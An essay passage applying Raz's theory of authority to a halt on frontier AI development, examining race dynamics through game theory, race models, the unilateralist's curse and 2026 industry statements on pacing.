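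Each day of a halt would mean 170,000 preventable deaths only if a superintelligence were ready to launch on the day the halt began and its cures reached everyone at once. A halt can also exempt specialised medical AI, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Delay would still do substantial harm, and more to some people than to others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier launch for hers, and Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out.

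On the forum LessWrong, one critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called its calculation technically correct but said that it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Critics also pointed out that people care about things besides their own life-years, such as the world not ending. Bostrom replied that the paper isolates one element of a complicated ethical question and does not claim to settle the whole question. That seems a fair defence, but anyone listing people's reasons for a halting actor also has to include the other elements.

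### Duties to strangers and to future people

A halt imposes large losses on developers and mainly protects other people. An order to stop can therefore seldom serve a developer unless the developer's reasons include its duties to others, as Raz holds they do.

*Authority and Harm*, a paper on orders that require people to harm others, illustrates this with the example of a volcanic eruption. Citizens must dig trenches to divert lava from crowded areas to emptier ones. They will save more lives if they follow their government's plan, because the trenches have to join up and the government may know more about where the lava will go. This gives the government authority over the diggers, even if their own homes were never in danger, because they have a duty to save strangers when they can.

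By the same reasoning, a developer has reason to protect the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill. It also has reason to help the patients whom AI might cure, because anyone who can relieve serious suffering has some reason to do so. A halting actor cannot count strangers' interests when they favour the halt and ignore them when they do not. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save her, which would give those at risk from AI a stronger claim than the patients, but the patients would still have some claim.

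Authority over the diggers does not extend to the people in the lava's path. According to *Authority and Harm*, a mistaken order can justify the diggers in sending lava towards innocent people, unless the mistake is clear, but it does not by itself make it harder to justify those people in defending themselves. Patients likewise need not accept a halt merely because developers must, although the parallel is imperfect because a delayed cure is not an attack. To forbid a patients' group to fund prohibited research, a halting actor would have to show that the order fits the patients' own reasons. It might succeed, because a dying patient has a strong reason to want a cure quickly but also a reason not to get it by exposing everyone else to a high risk of death.

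The life-expectancy calculations leave out future people, who could greatly change the balance. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper as showing that, once future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be best if they make extinction less likely. Few people would deny that developers have a reason not to endanger children who will be born in the next few decades. It is much more controversial to claim that anyone has a reason to bring about trillions of people who would otherwise never exist. If developers and patients do have that reason, an order could impose almost any burden on them and still count as a service. A halting actor would be wise not to rely on that reason. But where the interests of people now alive support a wait of only months or a few years, the case for halting for decades has to depend largely on future people, and the actor should admit this.

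### What the order rests on, and whether following it helps

The dependence thesis lets an authority give some weight to reasons other than its subjects' own. One of Raz's wordings, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, requires only that directives rest "in the main" on the subjects' reasons. A tax office, for example, may also prefer rules that are easy to administer. Kirby takes the thesis to govern how an authority reaches its decision, so that the authority must itself try to assess and weigh its subjects' reasons. A body that decided by tossing a coin would fail this requirement even if it picked the right halt.

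Suppose a company with a few months' lead stops its own training and orders its rivals to stop on the same terms, under the same inspectors. This sacrifice is good evidence that the company gave the order because of the danger, which is also a reason for its rivals to stop. It isn't proof, since the company might have run out of money and want to keep its competitors from advancing. If the company paused only its own work, it would claim no authority over anyone. Bostrom finds that kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement regime and expires when a competitor catches up.

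Suppose another company orders the same rivals to stop but continues its own training, and its internal records show that it wants to protect its lead. The order fails the dependence thesis, because the rivals have no reason to protect this company's lead. Following it might still help them. If each of five developers independently had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 18%, and it would fall to 4% if the other four stopped. A rival that had persuaded itself that its system was safe would do better by obeying. It might do worse if the leader, with no competitors left, used its AI to take power. So whether obedience helps depends on how dangerous the rivals' work was and what the leader does next.

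The case resembles that of George, whose Nazi employers gave him orders for reasons he rejected, although following the orders served his own reasons. Kirby counts the dependence thesis among the necessary conditions for authority. On that reading, a company that exempts itself has no authority, however much good obeying it would do. Raz's word "should" also allows a softer reading, on which the thesis is about how authorities should decide, but a badly motivated order may still bind. The stricter reading seems better here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that authority requires ruler and subject to share the relevant reasons in some way, and this company and its rivals do not. The rivals may still have to stop because their own work is dangerous, but they can do so while rejecting the company's claim to command them. If it next orders them to hand over their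 chips, they have no duty to defer to it.

A developer that exempts itself from a halt may still be acting in good faith. A fire officer may order everyone out of a building and stay inside to fight the fire. Similarly, the developer might keep one project running to build defences against dangerous systems already in circulation, which would be a reason its rivals share. If it refuses to accept outside inspectors, to give up any profit from the project, and to transfer the project to a body that its rivals help to run, it is probably protecting its lead.

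Governments can exempt themselves too, by halting civilian AI development while their armed forces continue it. Bostrom warns that a national security exemption could reduce democratic oversight and make a coup more likely. A government may sincerely believe that it needs the exemption to defend its residents, who have a reason to want to be defended. Developers in a rival country generally don't share that reason, so the exemption weakens any claim the government makes to authority over them.

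## Testing whether the AI race is a coordination problem that authority solves

Each AI developer may have reason to stop if its rivals stop, but none can make that happen alone. An actor that could stop them all at once would then help each one do what it already has reason to do. The actor would not need to know more about AI than the developers, just as a person who takes charge at a road accident does not need to know more first aid than the bystanders. This is probably the best argument a halting actor has, but it works only if the developers really are in this position.

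### One race and three games

Suppose two frontier developers must each choose whether to race or halt. The numbers here represent the weight of each developer's reasons in Raz's sense, which may differ from what its managers want. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe is a loss of 300 for each developer. If both halt, each gets 10, perhaps because it can keep selling its existing systems in a safer world. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

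Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if one developer races and 25% if both do, because competition makes them hurry. A developer that races alone can expect 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 300 = 40, while the one that halts can expect −0.15 × 300 = −45. If both race, each can expect 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 300 = −37.5. Changing only the two risks produces two other games.

| Risk if one races / if both race | Racing alone | Halting alone | Both race | Both halt | Game |
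|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 25% | 40 | −45 | −37.5 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% / 35% | −20 | −90 | −72.5 | 10 | Stag hunt |
| 15% / 30% | 40 | −45 | −55 | 10 | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, no matter what the other does. It gets 40 instead of 10 if its rival halts, and −37.5 instead of −45 if its rival races. So both race and each gets −37.5, although each would have gotten 10 if both had halted.

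The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Here, a developer that is sure its rival will halt should halt too, since racing alone would give it a payoff of −20. But if it expects its rival to race, it should also race. Two developers who would both prefer to stop may therefore keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

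In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the AI version, a developer does best to race if its rival has halted, and to halt if its rival is certain to race. The danger is that both keep racing because each hopes the other will halt.

Small changes in the risks can turn one game into another. With these values, racing against a halted rival is worthwhile only if the risk from a single racer is below 22.5%. If that risk is 15%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken once the risk from two racers passes about 27%. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so a halting actor will not know for certain which game its subjects are in. They may not be in any of the three. At 30% and 45%, for instance, each developer does better by halting whatever its rival does, and a developer that races has simply misjudged its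 own reasons. (If the risk from two racers were below about 11%, both would do better racing than halting, which is one reason why disagreement about the risk matters so much.)

The argument from coordination also requires winning to be worth a lot. If winning were worth 40 instead of 100, racing alone in the first game would bring −11 and joint racing −60, so each developer would have most reason to halt whatever the other did. A state might have a weighty reason to win if losing would leave its residents at the mercy of a hostile power. If a halting actor insists that developers race only out of greed or vanity, it weakens its best argument, because it is then describing people who ignore their reasons rather than people whose reasons lead them to race.

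### What an order to halt would add

In a stag hunt, each developer needs assurance that its rival will halt. In the example, a developer has most reason to halt once it thinks there is more than about a 37% chance that its rival will. The halting actor only has to raise each side's confidence above that level, and inspections may be enough to do so. Scher and colleagues make assurance a key aim of their draft agreement because the parties do not trust one another. They think inspectors could provide it because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. An order that provides this assurance easily passes the normal justification thesis, because once the rival is likely to comply, a developer acts best on its own reasons by complying too.

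In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that was certain of its rival's compliance would still gain 30 by racing, so assurance would not be enough and the actor has to enforce the halt. To remove the temptation, the penalty would have to exceed 30 if inspectors caught every violation, or 60 if they caught half.

But the need for a penalty raises a difficulty for the service conception. Each developer does best by racing in secret while everyone else obeys, so it would follow its own reasons better by cheating whenever it could get away with it. The order would then fail the normal justification thesis. The authority would have helped the developers as a group without giving any one of them a duty to obey. The penalty does not create that duty either, because it is only a threat.

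A defender of Raz can reply that the payoffs omit fairness. It is unfair to exploit a rival's restraint if the rival has given up a chance to win for the sake of everyone's safety. If fairness adds more than 30 to the value of halting when the rival has halted, the game becomes a stag hunt. The payoffs also omit the effects on everyone except the two developers. If each developer merely gave its rival's payoff the same weight as its own, it would compare joint totals of 20 when both halt, −5 when one races and −75 when both race, so it would halt whatever its rival did. Counting the rest of the population, who also die in a catastrophe, would usually strengthen the case for halting.

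So a prisoner's dilemma between reasons, rather than between profits or ambitions, can arise only if the participants are permitted to give priority to their own people. Governments plausibly are, up to a point. It is much harder to justify a company running a 15% risk of killing strangers because its own staff would benefit from winning. Such a company probably already has most reason to halt and is failing to act on it. Raz's theory allows for authority in these cases too, since he thinks an authority can help people prone to bias or temptation. Enforcement would then correct the company's failure to act on its reasons, and the actor's authority would no longer depend mainly on coordination.

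In chicken, the actor could choose who yields. The developer told to halt would do slightly better by obeying, since it would get −45 rather than the −55 from racing against a rival that will not stop. Choosing by fair lottery would give each developer an expected payoff of −2.5. If the developers instead randomised independently, using the only odds that neither would have a reason to change, each would expect about −31. OpenAI promised to yield in roughly this way in its 2018 charter, which said that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and would help it instead.

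However, an order that lets one developer continue is not a full halt, and it leaves everyone exposed to the 15% risk. Ordering both to stop would be better, but each would then be tempted to race alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the actor would again need penalties. Giving one of the competitors the power to choose the winner would also be strange. A company that ordered its rival to yield might be right that one of them should, but the rival could use the same argument to order the company to yield.

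### What race models add

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, whereas a two-by-two table only lets them be cautious or not. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

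If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team's best response to the others is to choose

s = μ/(ne),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Four teams would raise it to 75%. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, the risk disappears. That suggests a way of helping that is milder than a halt. An actor that could guarantee each developer and country a share of the benefits, whoever won, would lower e, and they would have less reason to cut corners.

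Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises when teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. When one team is only slightly behind, both it and the leader can see that a small sacrifice of safety would put it ahead. A halting actor that published each laboratory's progress might therefore speed up the race. It would be better for its inspectors to confirm compliance but keep progress confidential. This lesson has limits, though, because the teams in the model choose once and cannot make agreements. The model therefore leaves out the information that matters most in a stag hunt, which is whether others are keeping an agreement.

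In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman examine the race between states. Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption implies that racing is extremely dangerous. A state that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage might start a war to prevent it. The winner of the race might lose control of an AI it had built in a hurry, and if it kept control, the concentration of power would threaten its own democracy. They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In terms of the example, they think racing alone is worth less than halting together, even for the winner.

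If they are right, a treaty body could achieve a lot through inspections. But governments act on the risks they believe in. A government that is confident it can control its AI and deter an attack will still see a large advantage in racing alone, and inspections by themselves will not restrain it. A halting actor that is unsure what its subjects believe would therefore need both inspections and penalties, and the penalties would need a separate justification, as any use of force does.

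### How developers described the race in 2026

By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Fortune (2026). It warns that automating AI research may accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

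Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual label for this predicament. But the statement would fit a stag hunt equally well, since in both games a developer that expects its rivals to race has no reason to stop alone. The games differ in whether a developer would carry on if it were certain that everyone else had stopped, which the statement does not address. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge could be enough to get developers to stop together in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would not change what anyone has reason to do.

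In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could verify any commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes the plan as a proposal for embedded evaluators and "coordinated capability checkpoints", and reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do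 the same.

Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Someone who wants to slow down if others do would say this, but it is weak evidence because Amodei could say it without meaning it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and doubts that the industry can restrain itself. But if the race is a coordination problem, a chief executive who wants to slow down would still compete as long as others did, so Anthropic's conduct does not show that Amodei was insincere.

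A more serious obstacle to using this evidence to support a halt is that developers who want someone to coordinate a slowdown have not said that they would do better under an actor that ordered a complete stop. Amodei said in September that pacing did not mean halting training, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The example had only two options, racing and halting, but Amodei prefers a third, in which everyone slows down.

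Amodei proposes, among other measures, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates with a great deal of uncertainty that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If that is right, slowing down may not be enough, and a halting actor could argue that developers who want coordination have reason to accept a stricter form of it. But that argument would rely on Lifland's view of the risk as well as on the structure of the race.

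### Whether conventions would be enough

People often coordinate without anyone in charge. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how a practice such as driving on one side of the road can persist because each person expects the others to follow it and prefers to follow it if they do. Some philosophers infer that the need to coordinate does not justify authority. On their view, people already have reason to follow an existing convention without being told to. If there is no convention, an official can announce a solution, and people will adopt it because the announcement makes it the obvious one, so they don't need a duty to obey.

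Raz replies that this takes too narrow a view of coordination. Lewis's drivers know that they need to coordinate, and they hardly mind which side they drive on. In politics, people often don't realise that they need to act together, or they disagree about whether they should and on what terms. Part of an authority's work is to judge whether and when a common scheme is needed, and which one to adopt. People who disagree with that judgement will not treat it as information about how to get what they already wanted.

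The debate over pacing fits Raz's description well. Amodei and Lifland both want AI development to slow down, but Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Either scheme might work if everyone adopted it, but developers have no obvious reason to expect one rather than the other. An authority could choose one, but its choice would settle the matter only if it pre-empted the preferences of developers who favoured the other.

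Conventions also take time to form, and developers, unlike drivers who learn from near misses, may not survive the event that teaches them to stop. For the same reason, repetition offers only limited help with a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers in the first game played it repeatedly, and each responded to a single violation by racing in every later round, neither would gain by cheating as long as the next round counted for at least 39% as much as the present one. But each would have to notice the other's violation, and there would have to be another round in which to respond. The winner of an AI race might gain a lead so large that no rival could retaliate.

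Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In a stag hunt, such an accord could be useful because each company would learn what the others intend. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would restrain only companies willing to lose by keeping their word. Karpf makes a related point about Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks: the supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while the evaluators have no such power behind them.

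Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust rules might block a coordinated pause, since competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking them. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before it addresses safety. That is true of precautions it takes alone, but less obviously true of an agreement with rivals. If the rules do block such an agreement, developers need the government's help partly because of the government's own rules. A legislature could solve that part of the problem by permitting developers to agree, without ordering anyone to stop.

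### Whether the argument is circular

The coordination argument seems circular. An order to halt helps a developer only if its rivals are likely to stop too, so the actor has authority only if it is effective. But it is effective only if developers obey or fear it. If each developer has no duty to obey until the others do, and each waits for the others, none will ever have a duty to obey.

This would be a vicious circle if people obeyed only when they already had a duty to. But they also obey for other reasons, such as habit, fear, trust or the mistaken belief that they have a duty to. Obedience for any of these reasons can make a government effective, and its effectiveness can then help to make it legitimate.

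Most states are already effective before they turn to AI. Perez reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, while disputing the government's grounds. No law specifically about AI supported the order, and Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair statutory process. The government was still effective within hours or days because the company was already used to obeying American law. However, the order covered only access to one company's finished models, and a halt in training would require much more.

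For a new treaty body, the circle is a practical problem about who moves first, and the answer depends on the game. In the stag hunt above, a developer has reason to comply once it thinks its rival is at least 37% likely to comply, so the body can begin to bind developers well before it is sure of general obedience. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer has no reason to comply, however confident it is that its rival will, unless there are penalties or a duty of fairness. In chicken, if the body orders both developers to stop, each has reason to comply only if it thinks the other is less than 25% likely to comply. The better the body seems to control one developer, the less reason the other has to obey, unless the body can control both.

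Lifland suggests that the United States begin by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. This makes good sense in a stag hunt, where a signal that requires sacrifice can raise the other side's confidence. It is riskier in a prisoner's dilemma, where China might use the time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would draw level around six months into an American pause, so the pause would have to persuade China quickly.

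States can also make their treaty promises conditional, so that none has to go first. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of the industrialised group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A halt could similarly begin once every state with a frontier developer had joined. But this gives each required state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them never have.

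A large developer has a similar veto in practice. If its refusal alone would make the halt pointless, it can prevent the actor from acquiring authority over it by refusing. It would then have no duty to obey the ineffective actor, but the reasons that would have supported the order would remain. If it has reason to stop when others stop, it also has reason to help create a body that can stop them all, or at least to promise publicly that it will halt if its rivals do. A developer that says it is trapped in a race but declines to make such a promise should explain why.

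Fear can play a limited part in starting a halt. A developer's own fear of punishment cannot satisfy the dependence thesis, because it exists only once the actor has made a threat. But if the threat of sanctions will stop the developer's rivals, the developer can halt without letting them win the race, and its existing reason to avoid a catastrophe now supports obeying. So an actor that frightens every developer into compliance could pass the normal justification thesis with respect to each of them. It would still need a right to make the threats and the standing to give the order.

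## Testing authority separately for each developer

Frontier developers differ in how much they know about safety, how easily they can withdraw a model and how close they are to the most advanced systems. These differences matter because, under the normal justification thesis, an actor's authority over a developer depends on how what that developer would do under the actor's orders compares with what it would do without them. If a careless start-up and a laboratory with an excellent safety team received identical orders, perhaps only the start-up would have a duty to defer to the actor's technical judgement.

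A law that stopped frontier training would claim to bind every laboratory equally. Courts could enforce it against all of them, but on Raz's view it might have authority over only some.

### Dividing a domain into parts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, piecemeal authority can vary between directives as well as between people. But a developer that checked every directive before obeying it would lose the benefit of having an authority. Raz avoids this by testing whole domains. An actor has authority over a domain if it passes the test for the domain as a whole and there is no part where people can know that it fails.

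Suppose an actor claims authority over 100 questions about AI safety. A laboratory would get 75 right alone and 85 right by following the actor. But 20 of the questions concern biology, and on those the laboratory would get 18 right alone and only 10 by following the actor. If the actor's record makes this weakness clear, its authority covers only the other 80 questions. The laboratory can then get 93 right by following the actor on everything except biology. If nobody can know about the weakness, the actor has authority over all 100 questions, including the ones about biology.

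A developer might try to exploit this rule by exempting itself from every order it dislikes. It could single out orders that would make it lose its lead, but it would need evidence that it judges those cases better than the actor does, and its judgement is likely to be poor when its lead is at stake. It can't treat "mistaken orders" as a separate part of the domain, because it could identify them only by working through every case again.

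### Four subjects and three matters

Suppose the halting actor is an international body that is strong enough to stop all the leading projects. Its technical staff are competent but not the best in the field. It would probably have authority over some matters and not others, depending on the subject:

| Subject | Whether to train | How to make a model safe | When to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that knows more about safety than the actor | Yes, because it cannot stop its rivals alone | No, apart from common reporting rules | Only if a release could endanger outsiders or restart the race |
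| Laboratory that knows less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight publisher | Yes, if it is near the frontier | Only if it knows less than the actor | Yes, because it cannot recall a release |
| State | Yes, if rival states also stop | Mostly no, if it has a competent regulator | Only if the effects cross borders |

Evidence about a particular subject could change any of these answers. The better laboratory has no reason to replace its own method of containing a model with a weaker official one, since that would make the model more dangerous. It may still have reason to report its test results in the official format, even if its own format is better, because inspectors need to compare laboratories.

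An open-weight publisher might know as much about safety as the actor and still have reason to accept the actor's decision on release. Because the publisher cannot recall a model, it has more to gain than other developers from a binding second opinion. A state is unusual because it also gives orders to the developers in its territory. The actor might have the authority to forbid a state from running its own frontier project but none over how that state regulates chatbots.

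### Why the best laboratory may still have to stop

Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to start a training run that would be disastrous. Each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, and the halting actor has a 10% chance of wrongly permitting the run. On expertise alone, none of the laboratories has reason to defer to the actor, because doing so would double its error rate.

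But a single wrong decision is enough to cause the disaster. If each of the five laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At least one therefore goes ahead 23% of the time, compared with 10% if the actor decided for all of them. Each laboratory has reason to prevent the disaster as well as to avoid causing it, so even the one with the best judgment has reason to accept a common decision.

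Accepting the actor's decisions would make even the best laboratory only slightly less safe, because it could still hold back if the actor wrongly permitted a run. If all five laboratories keep checking for themselves, a disaster requires a mistake by the actor and another by at least one laboratory, which happens about 2% of the time if their errors are independent. If the best laboratory kept deciding for itself while the others obeyed, the risk would rise to at least 5%, since it could then cause the disaster by itself. In practice, laboratories may check less carefully once they have official approval, which would push the 2% risk back up towards 10%.

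The argument also depends on how many laboratories there are and how independent their errors are. Two such laboratories would produce a wrong go-ahead slightly less than 10% of the time, so the actor could not reduce the risk by deciding for them. With five laboratories, the figure falls from 23% to about 14% if half of each laboratory's errors come from a source they all share, such as a flawed safety test. If they always err together, it is only 5%, and replacing their judgement with the actor's would raise it. Real laboratories read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are probably far from independent.

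A common decision has a cost too. If the actor also wrongly blocks 10% of safe runs, people lose the benefits of those runs. Five laboratories deciding separately would almost never all hold back from a safe run. Let p be the chance that a run is dangerous, H the harm of a wrong go-ahead and C the cost of a wrong halt. Leaving the decision to the actor is then better than five separate decisions when

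0.126 × p × H > 0.10 × (1 − p) × C.

A wrong go-ahead has to be about seven times as bad as a wrong halt if one run in ten is dangerous, and about 78 times as bad if one in a hundred is. Someone who expects a wrong go-ahead to kill everyone will think either condition is easily met, at least for a short halt.

These figures support following a common decision, though not necessarily the actor's. If the five laboratories formed a committee and all accepted its majority decision, they would wrongly go ahead only about 0.1% of the time, assuming independent errors, which is far better than the actor would do. In reality, the laboratories would share an interest in going ahead, which would make their errors more alike. The normal justification thesis compares following the actor with acting without it, so the mere possibility of a better committee does not defeat the actor's claim to authority.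 But if such a committee already existed and worked well, the laboratories would have little reason to obey the actor instead.

### The unilateralist's curse

The five laboratories illustrate what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the unilateralist's curse. When several agents can each take a step that would affect all of them, and each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than would be best, even if every agent cares only about the common good. The agent who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits or underestimates the harm. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity that would restrain agents in this position from acting on their own judgement alone.

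The curse applies even to a developer that sincerely wants to help humanity. Commercial rivalry makes it worse by giving every developer a motive to err in the same direction.

Agents who understand the curse can partly correct for it. A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. In the example, each laboratory would need to cut its rate of wrong go-aheads from 5% to about 2% for the five together to do as well as the actor. They could do this by demanding stronger evidence before training, without anyone having authority over them. But the correction fails if one laboratory ignores it. If four laboratories err 2% of the time and the fifth errs 20% of the time, at least one wrongly goes ahead 26% of the time.

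Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, since people who ignored a cautious majority have often done a lot of good. The objection is weaker against a rule about actions that could kill everyone, because humanity survived whatever harm lone actors did in the past, so history contains no examples of that outcome.

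The same arithmetic is a reason not to have several actors that can halt development. Suppose two governments, a treaty body, a company and an AI system could each stop all frontier training. If each has a 10% chance of mistaking a safe run for a dangerous one, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will stop a given safe run. The actor that intervenes will tend to be the one most inclined to exaggerate the danger. This is a serious problem for pivotal acts, and for the arrangement that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, in which several great powers can sabotage one another's projects.

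A mistaken halt is usually less harmful than a mistaken training run because people can lift it. That is less true if the halt destroys data centres or starts a war. If at least three of the five actors had to agree, they would wrongly stop a safe run less than 1% of the time. If each actor missed a real danger 10% of the time, the group would also miss it less than 1% of the time. An actor considering a halt therefore has much the same reason as a laboratory to accept a common decision, provided there is time to reach one. If it insists that developers defer to a common decision about training but reserves the right to halt them on its own judgement, it should explain why the argument for deferring applies only to them.

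### Whether exemptions would undo a halt

Suppose the actor has authority over the leading developers of closed models but exempts open-weight publishers. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

If the exempt publishers kept up their pace, they would match the halted public models within months. They could then release stronger models that anyone could download. This might take longer because the leading laboratories have unreleased systems that are stronger than their public ones, and because publishers that learn from the leaders' work would have less to learn from once the leaders stopped. But neither obstacle would hold the publishers back indefinitely.

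An exemption this close to the frontier would also weaken the actor's authority over everyone else. The better laboratory accepts the order to stop training because the order also stops its rivals, and it loses that reason if a rival can carry on. Authority over whether developers near the frontier may train therefore tends to hold for all of them or none. The international lawyer Samantha Besson revises Raz's theory in a similar way in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016). She argues that an authority's ability to coordinate people who reasonably disagree can ground general, rather than only piecemeal, authority.

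Exemptions on other matters do much less damage. A laboratory that uses its own safety methods does not give its rivals a reason to resume training. Nor does a university group that is years behind the frontier. But the group's compliance makes no discernible difference to whether the halt succeeds, so it is unclear what reason the group has to comply.

Philosophers face the same problem with ordinary citizens, since a state can survive almost any one person's disobedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Wellman answers that people who benefit from a just collective effort owe it their fair share. But a fair share may be less than the authority demands. Raz and Leslie Green add that the reason to contribute to a collective good seems to be an ordinary one, to be weighed against others, whereas a binding directive is supposed to replace opposing reasons.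 A halting actor could reasonably ask the university group to report large training runs, but it would struggle to show that the group must close.

Exemptions don't have to undermine a halt if they depend on how close a developer is to the frontier and expire as the developer catches up. An exemption for all open-weight publishers would be a mistake because it would cover both a company just behind the leading laboratories and a student who publishes a tiny model. A limit on computing power, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, distinguishes better between these two cases, although the actor would have to lower the limit as training became more efficient.

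### Lessons from international law

International lawyers have asked whether Raz's theory can explain the authority of rules over states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* reports that the philosopher John Tasioulas applies the theory separately to each area of law and each state. The law on the use of force might have authority even if trade law does not, and human rights law might bind only those states that would treat people better by following it.

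This flexibility allows for what the entry calls justified exceptionalism. The United States might claim, for example, that it should be free of some limits on using force because it can do more than other states to advance justice. A poor country might claim exemption from environmental rules that burden it unduly. Similarly, the state with the most advanced AI might argue that it must continue in order to protect everyone from less scrupulous projects, and a poor state might argue that a research ban would burden it too heavily for a danger it did little to create. The poor state has the better case. If it is far from the frontier, exempting it would do little to weaken the halt, but exempting the leader would remove much of the other states' reason to stop.

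The timing of a halt may also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* describes the realist view that states care more about their power relative to others than about absolute gains. On that view, China would find it harder to accept a halt that preserves an American lead than one imposed when the two countries are level. Since a state has reason to protect its residents from a stronger rival, an international body might be able to bind the trailing state only if it offered that state some security in return for stopping.

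Expertise has proved a weak basis for international authority. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that international institutions can pool knowledge from many cultures, but Tasioulas doubts that knowing more is enough to give them practical authority. Knowledge also doesn't guarantee good decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study that found that the decisions of International Court of Justice judges closely match their home states' votes in the UN General Assembly. The inspectors of an AI treaty might also divide along national lines. Estimates of a halting actor's error rate should therefore be based on its actual decisions rather than its staff's qualifications.

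Beth Simmons, a political scientist, found that human rights treaties improve compliance mainly through domestic politics, without a foreign power having to step in. Courts, newspapers and employees of AI companies might similarly help make a government keep to a halt. This would probably work less well in countries that restrict the press and the courts. Slow improvements in compliance can be valuable for human rights, but they may come too late to stop a training run.

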